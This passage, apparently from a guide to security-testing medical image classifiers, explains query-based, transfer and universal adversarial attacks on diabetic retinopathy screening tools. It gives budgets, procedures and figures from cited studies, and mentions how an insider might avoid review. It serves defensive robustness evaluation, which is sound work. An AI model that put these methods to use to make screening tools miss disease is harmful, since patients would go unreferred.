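Suya and colleagues report that attacks that estimate gradients work better for finding the smallest damaging change. Attacks that do not estimate gradients, such as random search, tend to work better when the maximum change, ε, is fixed, especially when the limit applies to each pixel. A hospital usually fixes ε before the test, so random search is a sensible place to start.

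| What the tool returns | Attack to run first | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| A severity score, or scores for all classes | Square Attack | PGD with NES gradients |
| The top class and its score, when any error counts | Square Attack on the correct class's score | A label-only attack |
| The top class and its score, when the attacker wants a particular error | A label-only random search such as SignFlip | Square Attack adapted to the top score |
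| A label only | A random search such as SignFlip | HopSkipJump |

The third row follows from the experiment in the second section, in which a label-only attack (SignFlip) mostly did better than Suya and colleagues' attack, which uses the top class's score. Their attack, an adapted Square Attack, had to produce a chosen wrong label, and it clearly beat the earlier NES attack for this kind of output. Its search is restricted because the attacker can see the chosen label's score only while that label is on top, so the attack has to keep it there at every step.

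Despite this finding, a hospital should still use a retinopathy tool's scores when testing it. RetCAD always shows its severity score. When any error counts as a success, the correct class ranks first until the attack succeeds, so even a tool that shows only the top class's score reveals the correct class's score until then. With scores for every class, the best attacks succeeded almost every time within 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images.

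A hospital whose tool returns only labels should run at least two attacks, because *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (Duwe, 2026) reports that existing attacks either perform inconsistently across networks or take a long time to run. The choice of attacks also depends on the query budget. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) points out that methods like HopSkipJump use many queries to sample around the current image instead of moving it. The paper's attack makes faster early progress by using the edges in an image of the target class, and a method that follows the decision boundary can then take over.

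### Query attacks on medical models

Most of the query counts above come from tests on everyday photographs. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2026) tested models that answer written questions about medical images. The attacker had no access to the model's weights but could submit images and read the next-token scores, which indicate how likely each possible next piece of text is under the model. In a multiple-choice question, these scores work much like a classifier's scores for each class.

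The attack estimated gradients from these scores and favoured smooth changes to the image, which left fewer directions to search. It was tested on two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, and a general one, Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B, with images that included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. It changed more than 40% of the initially correct answers. Attacks that could change colours worked better than those limited to brightness, which suggests that colour photographs of the retina may be easier to attack than X-rays.

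The abstract doesn't give the number of queries behind the 40% figure, so a hospital can't use it to set a query budget. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses that harmless noise could change. A control with shuffled noise would show how many. The result is still good evidence for the study's main conclusion, that keeping the weights secret doesn't protect a medical model whose scores an attacker can read.

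Label-only attacks have also worked on medical classifiers. *Semantic aware adaptive binary search for black box attack* (Ma, 2024) reports success rates of 99.52% to 100% against breast ultrasound classifiers, with 24% fewer queries on average than the best earlier method. *Attacking medical images with minimal noise* is closer to screening because one of its targets is a diabetic retinopathy classifier. Its attack adds noise until the classifier makes an error, then looks for a smaller set of changed pixels that still causes the error.

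Some robustness tests of medical models allow very few queries. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* tested attacks on a program that outlines nodules, with 500 queries for each attack. One of these attacks, SimBA, changes one pixel at a time and needs one or two queries per pixel, so 500 queries would reach at most 0.2% of the pixels in a 512 by 512 greyscale image. If such an attack fails, the evaluator has learned very little about the rest of the image.

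### Setting a budget

Suppose a hospital tests 200 photographs and allows 5,000 queries for each. That makes a million queries, which take 11.6 days at one query per second. With 500 queries per photograph, the test takes 28 hours.

These are maximums, because an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds. If attacks on 120 of the 200 photographs succeed after an average of 400 queries, they use 48,000 queries, and the attacks on the other 80 use 400,000. The test then takes a little over five days. An evaluator who wants to know how far each score can fall has to continue after the first success and use the full query budget.

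The evaluator can also attack several photographs at once. Each Square Attack query depends on the result of the previous query for the same photograph, but not on queries for other photographs, so four copies of the tool could finish the million queries in under three days. With HopSkipJump, the evaluator can also submit the random copies in step 3 together.

A commercial service may accept more than one query per second. Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute when Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019, and a million queries at that rate take just over nine hours. Another company's image classifier cost $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, or about $2,400 for a million. Neither figure is for a medical product, but an attacker with a fast interface could probably run a much larger search than a hospital that submits photographs through a clinic's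 software.

Some queries to the live system are more likely than others to expose an attacker. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, study services in which certain outputs trigger a review. In screening, a positive result may send the photograph to a human grader, who might notice repeated submissions of the same eye. A test of the insider from the second section should therefore count positive results as well as total queries. A label-only attack may produce hundreds of positive results per photograph, because roughly half of the copies near the decision boundary are positive.

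A good starting image reduces the number of queries an attack needs. In one of Suya and colleagues' comparisons, starting Square Attack from images already attacked on surrogate models reduced the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117. An evaluator can also train a surrogate on the deployed model's outputs.

### Recognising a search that stopped too early

The evaluator should plot the share of photographs on which the attack has succeeded so far against the number of queries per photograph. The invented figures below show how many of 100 detected diseased eyes an attack has caused each of two tools to miss.

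| Queries per photograph | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 6 | 15 | 23 | 36 | 47 |
| Tool B | 12 | 27 | 30 | 31 | 31 |

At 500 queries, Tool A looks more robust, but by 5,000 the attack has made it miss 47 eyes, compared with 31 for Tool B. Tool A's curve is still rising when the query budget runs out at 5,000, so more queries would probably make it miss more eyes. Tool B's curve has levelled off. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off.

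A success curve that stays at zero may still rise with more queries. HopSkipJump starts far from the original photograph and moves closer, so with an ε of two grey levels it may record almost no successes for thousands of queries and then many. The evaluator should therefore also plot the median distance from the original. For Square Attack, the evaluator should plot the median score of the photographs that the tool still flags. If either median is still falling when the search ends, the search was too short.

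Even a real plateau shows only that this attack has stopped making progress. The evaluator can rerun the attack with different random choices and count a photograph as a failure if any run succeeds. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this on models trained to resist attacks, using 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, for a maximum of a million queries per image. Most hospitals couldn't run that many queries on each of 200 photographs, but they could do so for the 10 that came closest to failing.

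With Square Attack, the evaluator also has to choose the query budget before starting, because the schedule for shrinking the squares depends on it. The first 500 queries of a run planned for 10,000 use mostly large squares, so they reveal less about the classifier's robustness than a run planned for 500.

The average number of queries is a poor substitute for the curve, because researchers usually calculate it from successful attacks only. In one comparison that limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA's left out. On the images where all the attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

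### Rounding, caching and rate limits

An attack can also fail because of how the tool reports its results. Rounding does the most harm to finite-difference estimates. If changing one pixel moves a severity score by 0.0001 and the tool shows one decimal place, nearly every estimate is zero. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found the same problem in cybersecurity classifiers built from decision trees. Their scores stay constant over a range of inputs and then jump, so the finite differences within each range were close to zero and ZOO's perturbations amounted to random noise.

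Square Attack handles rounded scores better because it changes many pixels by the full ε. It can still stall, since it discards any square that doesn't improve the rounded score. An evaluator could let the attack keep squares that leave the rounded score unchanged, so that several small improvements can add up to one large enough to change it. A label-only attack is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the score's decimal places.

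If a tool caches results by patient or examination number, it may return the original score for every altered version of a photograph, making the classifier look perfectly robust. Caching by exact file doesn't cause this problem, because any altered photograph is a new file. Before the attack, the evaluator should submit photographs of a healthy eye and a badly diseased eye under the same number and check that the score changes. Submitting one photograph 20 times shows whether the score varies between identical queries. If it does, Square Attack may keep a square that only seemed to help because of this variation, so the evaluator should repeat the query before accepting a success.

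A rate limit can distort the result if the testing software records an error message as a failed attack. The evaluator should log such errors separately and resend the photographs. *When Background Matters* (2026), a paper on attacks against medical vision-language models, assumes that the provider can limit and log queries. If the provider blocks accounts that send thousands of nearly identical images, it should turn off the blocking while the evaluator measures the classifier itself.

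The evaluator has reason to insist on the isolated test instance described in the third section, because submitting a million altered photographs to the live tool could send graders thousands of referrals and delay real patients. A long test also needs protection against updates, because a new version installed partway through would mix the results of two classifiers. To detect an update, the evaluator can submit the same 10 unaltered photographs every morning and stop the test if any score has changed.

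## Testing by transfer from other models

An outsider who can't query a classifier can still attack it by computing an adversarial example on a different model and hoping that the example transfers. An evaluator simulates this attacker by building surrogate models, attacking them, and submitting the altered photographs to the target model. This takes far fewer queries than the searches in the previous section. But an attack may fail because the surrogates were poor, even if the target is easy to fool.

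### Nearby decision boundaries

Two classifiers trained for the same task tend to change their answers at similar points as an input is altered. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They altered each image in a fixed direction until one neural network's answer changed, then checked how much more or less they had to alter it to change a second network's answer.

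The first network's decision boundary was an average of 1.64 away in the direction of an adversarial example, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 apart. These are Euclidean distances over all pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of about 2 would therefore typically cross both boundaries. Adversarially training the second network widened the gap to 0.63, but the attack could still cross it because changes of up to 5 were allowed. That limit is equivalent to changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by about 46 grey levels. If a hospital permits changes of only two grey levels per pixel, the attack has much less room to overshoot the first boundary.

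The two models' boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as towards a random image. This was true for most pairs of models, even when one was a neural network and the other a much simpler linear classifier.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which they failed to transfer between two kinds of model, and concluded that a model can resist transferred examples but be vulnerable to direct attack. A retinopathy tool could pass every transfer test and still be fooled by an attacker who has its weights.

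### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer through gradients. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. If the attack may change the image by a total distance of ε, the target's loss rises by approximately

Δℓ ≈ ε · cos(ĝ, g) · ‖g‖

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient, which shows how sharply its loss responds to small changes. The formula is a first-order approximation because it assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the change. When ε limits each pixel separately, the attack uses only the signs of ĝ:

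Δℓ ≈ ε · Σ sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ

Suppose a tool uses only two pixels. It multiplies their values by 0.3 and 0.4, adds the results and subtracts a constant. The tool flags any score above 0, and a diseased eye scores 1.2. The loss is the negative of the score, so lowering the score raises the loss. The table compares attacks computed on the target and on two surrogates.

| Attack computed on | Multipliers | Cosine with target | Drop in target's score, total distance 2 | Drop in target's score, 2 levels per pixel |
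|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.3, 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Surrogate A | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| Surrogate B | 0.4, −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Surrogate A has the wrong multipliers but the right signs, so with two levels per pixel its attack produces the same image as the white-box attack. The target's score falls to −0.2 and the patient gets no referral. Surrogate B has one wrong sign, so its attack brightens a pixel that it should darken, and the target's score rises to 1.4.

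The same example shows why the distance between boundaries matters. Suppose surrogate A gives this eye a score of 0.6. Darkening both pixels by one level lowers that score to −0.1, so the surrogate now misclassifies the eye. The target's score is still 0.5 and falls below 0 only after a second level of darkening. An evaluator who stopped at the surrogate's first error would record a failed transfer. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole allowance to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong class.

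The formula also shows why a failed transfer is hard to interpret: the evaluator sees only the combined effect of two factors. The loss may rise only slightly because the target's gradient is small, which suggests a robust tool, or because the surrogate's gradient points in a different direction.

Demontis and colleagues compared surrogates by training models to tell images of eights from nines, using different images for the target and the surrogates. Attacks built on strongly regularised surrogates, which training had kept simple and smooth, transferred better on average, even when those surrogates were trained on only 20% of the surrogate data. A complex model's loss depends more on which images happened to be in its training set, so an attack built on it may exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. Most of these surrogates were linear classifiers or very small neural networks, so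 the finding may not hold for deep networks that read retinal photographs. It supports using a strongly regularised surrogate alongside others.

### Running the test

For a retinopathy tool, the procedure could be:

1. Collect public and local retinal photographs, and keep the patients in the test set out of the surrogates' training data.
2. Train or download several surrogates that differ in architecture, starting weights and training photographs.
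3. Check the surrogates, as described at the end of this section.
4. Compute the attacks with the full ε, and save the images in the format the tool accepts.
5. Submit each altered photograph to the tool once, along with the original and a version with shuffled noise.

Combining two architectures, two kinds of starting weights and two sets of training photographs gives eight surrogates. Attacking each surrogate separately and all eight together, with two methods, produces 18 altered versions of each photograph. For 200 photographs, that makes 3,600 attacks, 3,600 controls and 200 originals. These 7,400 queries take about two hours at one per second.

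The evaluator then has to decide how to count successes. Suppose the best of the 18 attacks makes the tool miss 30 of 100 diseased eyes it had detected, but 55 are missed under at least one attack. An estimate of robust accuracy should use 55, because it counts every attack tried. An outsider who can send only one version of each photograph would cause at most 30 misses, and only by choosing the best attack without seeing the results. To simulate that choice, the evaluator can pick the attack that works best on a surrogate reserved for this purpose, and record the choice before submitting anything to the tool.

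### Momentum, varied inputs and ensembles

An attack that follows one surrogate's gradient for many steps can become too specific to that surrogate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 everyday photographs. The table shows how often some of them fooled the surrogate (a ResNet-50) and a vision transformer that the attacks had not used. A ResNet-50 passes small filters over the image, while a vision transformer splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. Iterated FGSM is closely related to PGD.

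| Attack | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% |
| With momentum and varied inputs | 98.7% | 27.5% |
| With momentum and four surrogates, including ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 32.2% |

Wang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures cover every misclassified image, including any the model would have got wrong without an attack.

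Iterating made the attack far stronger on the surrogate and weaker on the transformer. This fits with Bortsova and colleagues' retinal results, in which FGSM transferred better than PGD at the smaller limit. Momentum reduces the problem by adding each new gradient to a running total:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attack moves each pixel according to the sign of its running total, m. The division puts all the gradients on the same scale, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Suppose μ is 1 and one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 2, 1, −1 and 2. The running totals are 2, 3, 2 and 4, so the attack keeps brightening the pixel. Iterated FGSM would darken it at the third step because that one gradient is negative.

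Input variation randomly resizes and pads the photograph before computing each gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions, so it can't depend on the exact position of every pixel. This may be especially useful when the vendor hasn't disclosed how the tool resizes its images.

An ensemble attack averages the outputs or losses of several surrogates to find an input change that makes all of them err. Using four surrogates instead of one raised the error rates of four unseen transformer models from 14.5–28.1% to 32.2–67.5%. Variety among the surrogates seems to matter. When the ensemble was made by randomly altering a single ResNet-50, the transformer in the table misclassified only 18.2% of images, and Wang and colleagues attribute such weak results largely to a lack of diversity. A hospital therefore gains little from using eight near-copies of the same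 network as surrogates.

A hospital should check published averages before using them to choose an attack. The four-surrogate attack averaged 66.8% across 13 models and defences, but this falls to 52.2% when the four surrogates themselves are excluded. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did worse than an older one, which they attribute to comparisons that left out strong earlier methods. The strongest input-varying attack in their tables is OPS, which also adds random perturbations. It reached 90.6% on the transformer with only ResNet-50 as its surrogate, so an evaluator in 2026 should probably include it.

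All these attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, eight times the limit in the hospital's example threat model. Suya and colleagues report that halving the limit to eight levels can reduce success rates to below 60% in a setting where nearly every attack otherwise succeeds. The percentages therefore don't predict how a retinopathy tool would perform at a limit of two levels, and even the ranking of the attacks could change.

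### Comparing attacks by time

Wang and colleagues set untargeted attacks to run for ten iterations. This favours methods that do more computation in each iteration, for example by computing gradients on many versions of an image. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about the success rate and the time available, not the number of iterations, so comparisons should give each attack the same running time.

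In tests where attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, an attack that combines momentum with varied inputs (MIDI-FGSM) did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 iterations. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of images. Given enough iterations, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, which still took less time than the usual 40 iterations of Admix-FGSM. A hospital that copied the usual iteration count could therefore choose the wrong attack and stop it too early.

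Results on the surrogate are little help in deciding when to stop an attack. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the attacks fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. But against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten iterations, even though the surrogate's loss kept growing.

A surrogate left out of the attack can be a better guide to how many iterations to use. The evaluator saves each image after 10, 30, 100 and 300 iterations, tests all four versions on that surrogate, and submits the version from the most damaging stage to the tool. The choice is still a guess about the target, but it is based on a model that the attack didn't optimise against.

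### Training a surrogate on the tool's own answers

With query access, the evaluator can train a surrogate to imitate the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, start with a small set of images, ask the target to label them, and train a surrogate on those labels. They then create a new image from each existing one:

new image = x + λ · sign(∇ₓFₗ(x))

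Fₗ is the surrogate's output for the label l that the target gave, and λ is the step size. The step changes the pixels in the direction to which the surrogate's answer is most sensitive, so the next labels help it learn where the target's boundary lies. The target labels the new images, the surrogate trains again on the larger set, and the cycle repeats. (Random noise images didn't work as training data, probably because they looked nothing like digits.)

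The researchers tried this on MetaMind, an online service that had trained a digit classifier for them without revealing the model. Starting from 150 MNIST digits, they built a surrogate that was only 81.20% accurate, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on it. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate was 67.00% accurate and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the examples, so the attack didn't need any of the target's training data.

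A hospital shouldn't expect similar success with retinal photographs. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 grey levels. Suya and colleagues also report that surrogates built this way fail for complex image classification tasks. Newer methods of model extraction, which copy a model through queries, look more promising, but one of them needs at least four million queries for models that classify small everyday pictures. However, an attacker only needs a surrogate with the same weaknesses as the target, which Suya and colleagues consider easier than copying all its answers.

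The hospital has a large supply of real photographs, so it can rely less on synthetic ones. If it creates synthetic photographs, the number of queries doubles with each cycle, so 200 photographs become 12,800 after six cycles. Papernot and colleagues limit this growth by extending only a random selection of the images in later cycles. If the hospital doubles the set three times and then adds 400 images in each of three further cycles, it needs 2,800 queries, which take about 47 minutes at one per second. A tool like RetCAD also returns severity scores, and a surrogate trained on those learns more from each query than one trained on labels.

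This surrogate simulates the insider in the threat model, so its results should be reported separately from those for an outsider who can't query the tool.

### Starting with transfer and finishing with queries

A hybrid attack uses surrogates to reduce the number of queries. The hybrid in Suya and colleagues' comparison from the previous section first submits adversarial examples computed on four surrogates, then runs Square Attack on the images whose examples failed to transfer. It succeeded on every image and reduced the average from 2,317 queries to 117. A published attack that uses the same surrogates to choose its search directions needed 1,242 queries on average and succeeded on 97.7% of images.

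The hybrid's low average depends on how many images transfer immediately. If 95% of images needed one query and the other 5% needed Square Attack's usual 2,317, the average would be 117. If only 20% transferred, it would be about 1,854. Both figures assume that the remaining images are no harder than average and that failed transfers don't shorten the search. A hospital with poor surrogates should therefore keep the full query budget from the previous section.

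When the tool returns scores, the evaluator can start each search from the altered photograph that lowered the score most, even if the tool still flagged it. The limit ε must apply to the difference from the original photograph. Otherwise, the two stages together could change a pixel by twice the permitted amount.

Other hybrids use the target's outputs to improve the surrogates, either by training them further or by giving more weight to those that behave most like the target. The evaluator should do this with photographs outside the test set, because an attack tuned on the test photographs may look stronger than it would be on photographs of new patients.

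### Checking the surrogates

Evaluators of commercial tools usually don't have the vendor's proprietary photographs, and published transfer rates rarely reflect this. According to Bortsova and colleagues, earlier black-box studies of medical models all trained the surrogates on the same data as their targets. A hospital that repeats such an attack with a surrogate trained on public data may get a lower success rate and mistake the difference for robustness.

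No one has established how many photographs are enough to train a surrogate. Suya and colleagues suggest that attackers could require a surrogate's accuracy to be within a chosen margin of the target's, and they note a lack of studies that vary the amount of data. The evaluator therefore has to test the surrogates.

The evaluator can practise on a model whose weaknesses are already known. For example, they can use one of Bortsova and colleagues' published retinopathy models as a stand-in for the commercial tool, attack it using surrogates trained on other photographs, and compare the result with a white-box attack. If only the white-box attack succeeds, the surrogates or the method need improvement.

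The evaluator can also build the attacks without using some of the surrogates, then test the attacks on those as stand-ins for the target. At least one stand-in should differ from the surrogates used to build the attacks in architecture, starting weights and training photographs, since the real target probably will. The invented figures below show, for two hospitals' tests, what share of the diseased eyes detected without an attack were missed under attack.

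| | Held-out surrogate, similar design and data | Held-out surrogate, different design and data | Commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 85% | 20% | 15% |
| Hospital 2 | 85% | 70% | 15% |

Hospital 1's attacks barely work on a different surrogate, so their failure on the tool is not evidence that the tool is robust. Hospital 2's attacks work on both stand-ins, so their failure on the tool makes it more likely that the tool is robust to transferred attacks. But Hospital 2's surrogates may all share something the tool lacks, such as training on public photographs.

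Agreement on unaltered photographs is easier to check, but the raw percentage can mislead. If a tool flags 150 of 1,000 patients, a surrogate that flags nobody agrees with it 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The surrogate that flags nobody gets a kappa of 0. Suppose another surrogate flags 150 patients, including 100 that the tool also flags. The two agree on 90% of patients, and chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.61. If the tool returns scores, the evaluator can also check whether the surrogate ranks the photographs in a similar order.

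A surrogate can classify clean images accurately even when its gradients align poorly with the target's. Papernot and colleagues found "no strong correlation" between accuracy and transfer when they attacked a traffic sign classifier. Attacks from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, attacks from two with 71.42%. In their digit experiments, however, accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76% across nine architectures, and the correlation works out at 0.88, or 0.81 without the surrogate that copied the target's architecture. Low agreement with the target is therefore a warning sign, but high agreement doesn't establish that an attack will transfer.

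If the tool returns raw scores, the evaluator can check more directly how well the surrogate's gradients align with the tool's. The evaluator adds small random patterns to an input and subtracts them from it, as in the NES attack, and records how much each change shifts the tool's score and the surrogate's. The correlation between the two sets of shifts estimates the cosine between the gradients. Demontis and colleagues note that alignment can't be measured directly in a black-box attack, but they assume an attacker who can't query the target.

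With 400 patterns, or 800 queries, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to detect a cosine of 0.3 but not one of 0.02. Even 0.02 could help an attacker, because a random direction in a photograph with 786,432 values typically has a cosine of only about 0.001. Detecting a cosine of 0.02 would take tens of thousands of queries, so a result near zero after 800 doesn't rule out a useful surrogate.

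## What transfer results mean for screening tools

The harm a transferred attack does to a medical classifier depends largely on what the surrogate and the target have in common. Bortsova and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes.

### Shared starting weights

The study used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and initialized each network with either ImageNet or random weights. The retinal models were trained to detect referable retinopathy, the X-ray models 14 conditions, and the lymph node models breast cancer that had spread. In the first experiment, each surrogate was trained on the same images as its target. The perturbation limit ε was 0.02, or about 2.5 grey levels. The table gives AUCs averaged over FGSM, PGD and both target architectures.

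| Surrogate's architecture | Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same as target | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same as target | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
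| Same as target | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

For a pretrained retinal model, the surrogate's starting weights mattered more than its architecture. Attacks built on a pretrained surrogate with a different architecture lowered the model's AUC to 0.24, while attacks built on a randomly initialised surrogate with the same architecture lowered it only to 0.80. An outsider who can match only one of the two should therefore match the starting weights, and an evaluator simulating that outsider should do the same.

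A vendor could make attacks harder by giving up pretraining, but a retinopathy tool would then be less accurate even if no one ever attacked it. The randomly initialised models had an AUC of 0.86 on unmodified photographs, the same as the pretrained models had under attack from the least similar surrogates.

The lymph node images were an exception. Pretraining didn't improve the AUC on clean images, and attacks transferred better between randomly initialised models of the same architecture (0.41) than between pretrained ones (0.61). Bortsova and colleagues think that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when that knowledge is useful for the new task. If so, two pretrained retinal models would share many features, while two pretrained lymph node models would share few. The order of the results fits this explanation, since pretraining raised the clean AUC by 0.08 for retinal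 photographs, 0.03 for X-rays and nothing for lymph nodes. But three kinds of image are too few to establish a correlation, and the explanation doesn't account for lymph node attacks transferring less well between pretrained models than between randomly initialised ones.

Which attack transfers better also depends on pretraining. FGSM transferred better than PGD between randomly initialised retinal models, but PGD did slightly better between pretrained models of different architectures, according to Bortsova and colleagues' results for individual models. PGD lowered the AUC of a pretrained DenseNet-121 to 0.16, compared with 0.20 for FGSM. An evaluator who doesn't know how the vendor initialised the tool should run both attacks.

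### Training on different patients

The next experiment used only random starting weights and varied the surrogate's training images. Some surrogates were trained on the target's own images, some on about as many images from other patients, and some on half as many.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
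| Same as target | Same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same as target | Other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same as target | Other patients, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Other patients, half as many | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate had the target's architecture and was trained on the same images, the attack lowered the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. With a different architecture and half as many photographs, all from other patients, it lowered the AUC only to 0.80. The number of photographs had a surprisingly large effect. For surrogates with the target's architecture, switching to other patients reduced the drop in AUC by 0.12, and halving the data reduced it by a further 0.19. Half the data was still about 19,500 photographs, more than most hospitals could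 label for a security test.

These averages combine very different results for the two architectures. When Bortsova and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 retinal model with PGD, training the Inception-v3 surrogate on other patients' photographs raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.74. For a DenseNet-121 model and surrogate, the same change made almost no difference (0.53 and 0.51). Keeping the training photographs private protected only the Inception-v3 model, and nobody could have predicted this from the two models' accuracy.

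None of the models in this table had any pretraining, so the figure of 0.80 may not apply to a small company that fine-tunes a public network on private data, even if an outsider lacks the company's photographs and guesses the wrong architecture. A third experiment by Bortsova and colleagues is closer to that case. They trained targets on about 3,900 retinal photographs and surrogates on about 39,000 from other patients. Pretrained targets had an AUC of 0.88 on clean images. Under attack, the AUC fell to 0.45 when the surrogate was pretrained but had a different architecture, and to 0.13 when the architecture matched too. Private data therefore gave little protection to models whose starting weights were public.

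The AUC of randomly initialised targets barely changed in the same test, from 0.61 to 0.60, but no screening programme would use a classifier with an AUC that low. The lymph node exception also disappeared with these small training sets. When the architectures matched, the attack lowered the AUC by 0.06 for pretrained models and by 0.03 for randomly initialised ones, but both effects are too small to matter much.

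### One pattern for every image

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Such a pattern suits someone who has tampered with the software between the camera and the classifier, because the software only has to add the same stored pattern to each file.

Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, made universal adversarial patterns without any medical images. They attacked classifiers, pretrained on ImageNet, for skin lesions, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Their method starts with a blank pattern and 100,000 everyday photographs. It applies FGSM to one photograph after another, adds each result to the pattern and keeps the total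 within a fixed limit.

For skin lesions and X-rays, the limit was 4% of an average image's size, measured over all pixels together. The patterns changed the predicted class of about 80% of skin images and 50% of X-rays. With a limit of 8%, measured by the largest change to any pixel, they changed 40 to 60% of the OCT results. (This "fooling rate" counts every changed prediction, including predictions that were wrong to begin with.)

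The 50% for X-rays may be the most alarming of these results for screening, although it sounds the mildest. The pattern made the classifier call nearly every X-ray normal. Half of the X-rays really were normal, so their predictions couldn't change, and the fooling rate could hardly exceed 50%. When Minagi and colleagues aimed a pattern at the "normal" class, the Inception-v3 model called 97.6% of the 540 test images normal and classified only 13 as pneumonia. Since 270 patients had pneumonia, the model must have missed at least 257 of them, or 95%. A random pattern of the same size had little effect.

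Models trained from random weights were harder to fool with patterns made from everyday photographs. Even at twice the limit, these patterns changed only 22.2% of X-ray predictions and 50.0% of skin lesion predictions. They changed 75.3% of OCT predictions at that limit, so avoiding ImageNet pretraining is not a complete defence.

Minagi and colleagues needed the gradients of the model they were attacking to compute these patterns. The experiment therefore shows that someone who has stolen a classifier's weights doesn't also need patient data to attack it, but not that an outsider could expect a pattern made on a surrogate to work on a commercial tool.

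### Attacks through a shared backbone

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that is trained on a broad collection of images and can be adapted to many tasks. The foundation model's weights are often public even when the finished product is secret, so an outsider can get an exact copy of part of the target.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested how much that part is worth to an attacker. Their backbone attack uses PGD to increase

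L = 1 − cos( B(x̂), B(x) )

where B(x) is the list of features that the backbone computes from the original image and B(x̂) the list for the altered one. The loss is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. (The attack has to begin from a slightly noisy copy, because at the original image the loss is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.) It needs no diagnoses and no knowledge of the layers that the developer added. If those layers receive features that no longer describe the image, their answer is likely to be wrong.

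The researchers trained 352 models from 21 public backbones. For one backbone, they also trained pairs of models with the same data and settings but slightly different final weights, to simulate an attacker who knows everything about the target except its weights. Attacks made using only the backbone transferred about as well as attacks made using the paired models. Once the attacker had the backbone, knowing more about the training helped little.

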